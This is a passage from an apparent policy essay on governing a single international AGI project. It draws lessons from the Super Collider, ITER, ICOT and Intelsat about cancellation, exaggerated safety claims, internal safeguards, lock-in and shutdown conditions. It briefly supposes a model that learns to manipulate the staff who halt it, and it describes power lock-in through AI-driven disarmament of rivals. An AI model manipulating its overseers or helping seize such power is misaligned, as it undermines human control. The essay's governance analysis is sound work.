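| Slow everything down for ten years with a crude limit on computing | 50% |
| Nothing | 20% |

These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is useful. Safety researchers make the most progress when they can study systems similar to the dangerous ones, use capable AI to help, and have enough computing power for safer methods that need more of it. A slowdown that comes too early can even do harm, because it uses up political support and any lead over rivals.

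By that standard, an AGI project that spent five years arguing over hiring and contracts would gain little safety, because its researchers would have no advanced models to study. ITER's engineers used some of their delay well, replacing the beryllium wall with tungsten, but they knew what they wanted to change.

### If governments cancel a monopoly

When Congress cancelled the Super Collider, particle physics continued at CERN, and what remained in Texas was harmless. If an AGI project with a monopoly were cancelled, it would leave much more behind, and what it left could be dangerous.

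| | Super Collider | AGI project with a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 15 miles of tunnel | Data centres that any AI company could use |
| Staff | Physicists facing a job shortage | Engineers whom every rival would want to hire |
| Results | None | Trained models that anyone with a copy could run |
| Law | No ban on rivals | A ban that governments must keep or lift |

MacAskill's draft treaty answers some of the questions about ownership by making the international organisation, rather than the contractor, the owner of the models and other intellectual property. But the draft contains no procedure for winding the project up.

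If Congress stopped paying and the United States withdrew, it would still have half of the project's data centres on its soil, unless the other founders used their kill switches, and probably the company that had trained the models. The other eight founders would have the remaining data centres and could decrypt the weights without American consent, because that takes two-thirds of the nine founders, or six. Each side would then have part of an AGI programme and a strong reason to finish it before the other did.

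ICOT's engineers returned to their companies with new skills, which was one of the best results of the Fifth Generation project. Staff leaving an AGI project would likewise bring its most dangerous methods to their new employers, and nobody could take that knowledge back.

The ban might not survive either. Members would have promised not to train large models without the organisation's approval, and a cancelled organisation couldn't approve or inspect anything. Governments would have three main options. They could keep the ban, but countries outside it would catch up. They could give the monopoly to the contractor, which would put a private company in control of the technology. Or they could lift the ban and let everyone race. Lifting it seems most likely, because companies would lobby for it and governments would be afraid of falling behind.

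That race could be more dangerous than the one the project had replaced. The project would have built more data centres than companies would have built on their own, and the chips in them would speed up whoever got them. Plan A treats this as a serious problem, which it calls "dry tinder". It puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50%. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives one co-author's estimate of around 20% for the risk that a secret project would overtake the agreement or be on course to do so. Both estimates are for a deal between countries with many companies, so they apply only loosely to a single project.

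Plan A's remedy is to make the extra chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres against the other, so each would destroy the other's if the deal collapsed, and both would fall back on smaller agreed reserves. It's hard to imagine Congress paying for data centres on China's border. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A for assuming the political change it depends on, and notes that its authors give the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening.

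*Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly sympathetic review, suggests that a later race might not be worse. Researchers would know more by then about how to make AI share people's goals, and this might matter more than the speed of the race. If so, a cancelled AGI project could still have been worthwhile, provided its managers had spent the time on safety research and published the results.

A project could also lose its credibility but keep its funding. The Human Brain Project did, and it survived by changing its goal. If a monopoly lost its credibility, its best researchers would leave, but the ban would stop them from training frontier models anywhere in the member countries. Someone who only wants AI to slow down might accept that, but it would be terrible for anyone who also wants the democracies to stay ahead.

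### Pressure to show results

A project is most likely to exaggerate when its funding depends on impressing people who can't check its claims. Markram was in that position in the flagship competition, and so were the American officials who defended the Super Collider's price to Congress.

An AGI project that had paused for safety would be in an especially weak position at budget time, because it would be spending billions of dollars a year on chips that were losing value, with no new model to show for it. Its managers might exaggerate how close they were to AGI, tell politicians they had solved the safety problem when they hadn't, or cut safety work to get training started again. A false claim about safety would be much more dangerous than a false claim about progress, and harder for outsiders to detect.

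The four projects damaged budgets, careers and reputations, but they did not harm the public. If a brain simulation doesn't work, nobody outside the project gets hurt. The cases are evidence of how managers behave under pressure, but not of how much harm that behaviour could do in an AGI project. Judging that requires an argument about AI itself.

ITER offers one example of a delay that worked as a safeguard. In 2022, the French nuclear regulator refused to let assembly continue. It may have been too strict about radiation, but it did not answer to ITER's Council and did not need the reactor to succeed, so it was free to make an unpopular decision.

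Hastings-Woodhouse expects the incentives inside an AGI project to favour people with less cautious views on safety, and proposes several protections:

- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but keeping it halted would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.
- The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.
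- One team would estimate the risks, and different people would decide what to do about them.
- Analysts studying China's progress would work separately from the engineers, who might otherwise exaggerate it to justify going faster.

The last rule comes from the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later believed they had taken too many risks because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress.

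These are good rules, but they would all operate inside one government. A president determined to beat China could appoint more compliant board members or ask Congress to weaken the board. Outsiders would also see less than they did at ITER, where a journalist used the Freedom of Information Act to get internal estimates. The act exempts classified documents, and an AGI project would have many of them.

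### Lock-in and how to end it

ITER's magnets and ICOT's special machines are examples of technical lock-in, and ITER's members are an example of commitment lock-in. Critics of a single AGI project mainly fear power lock-in, and the four cases provide almost no evidence about that.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how power lock-in could happen. The project's governing board would decide what its AI obeyed. If AI then improved very quickly, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building rival AI. It would effectively be a world government, even if nobody had planned one. This depends on a fast and concentrated intelligence explosion, which Forethought considers possible but uncertain.

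According to Forethought, a private company is less likely to get that far, because its own government could take control of it. Forethought still prefers a project led by several governments, because company boards were not designed to govern political power. That preference is reasonable, but such a project would lose the check that a government has over a company and would rely on its members to restrain one another.

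Different kinds of lock-in call for opposite remedies. If a project is easy to stop, governments are less likely to waste money on it, but its ban on rivals is more likely to collapse. If it is hard to stop, the ban is more likely to last, but whoever controls the project is also harder to remove.

One remedy is a temporary treaty. Intelsat's 1964 agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. The talks began in 1969 and the permanent terms took effect in 1973, so the temporary arrangement lasted more than eight years. Forethought's history of Intelsat records that American negotiators had tried to make it last as long as possible.

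MacAskill's version has two weak points. The five-year countdown to permanent terms starts when the project reaches AGI, and an expert committee would settle the date if necessary. Whoever benefits from the temporary terms would have a reason to argue that the system wasn't AGI yet, though the 2045 deadline limits how long they could do so. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail. A default that hurt the strongest member, such as an automatic cut in its votes, would give it a reason to reach agreement, but only while the other members could still enforce the penalty.

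Expiry dates have a mixed record. The one in ITER's agreement gives members a natural point to leave, but it falls long before the current plan ends. Congress decided the Super Collider's funding every year, in effect giving it an annual expiry date, which was too often for Japan to trust the project. Funding an AGI project for three to five years at a time might be a sensible compromise.

It would be safer to let the project's funding lapse automatically but keep the ban on rivals until governments voted to lift it. If everyone knew when the ban would end, companies and governments would stockpile chips and start racing the day it ended.

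That requires separate institutions for the project and the ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a treaty, proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that shows how an institution for the ban could work. Governments would prohibit the largest training runs. Developers would report somewhat smaller runs to an international monitoring body, which could pause a run if it found something alarming. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of these smaller runs. Such a body could survive the cancellation of an AGI project, and it could also stop the project. It would need clear rules for deciding what to allow. A critic of Plan A objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor computing but has almost nothing on how they would agree about what to prohibit.

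Preset stopping conditions could apply to a training run or to the whole project. A training run could stop if the project's own tests detect dangerous abilities. In its series on international AGI projects, Forethought also suggests that the United States could promise to pause for one month when AI crosses certain thresholds, and use that month to bring other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very short for this, given that Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on the permanent terms for a satellite network.

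Ending the whole project needs different conditions. Governments might agree to close it if it failed a fixed number of safety reviews, or if an outside developer stayed ahead of it for a year. In 1992, GAO similarly suggested attaching conditions to the Super Collider's funding.

Members would have to write these conditions before the project started, and choose outsiders to judge whether it had met them. They would also have to agree who would keep or destroy the weights, who could buy the chips, and which rules the staff would still have to follow. Brundage is right to want a shutdown plan in advance, because once the project had a powerful model, the members would be negotiating over who got to keep it.
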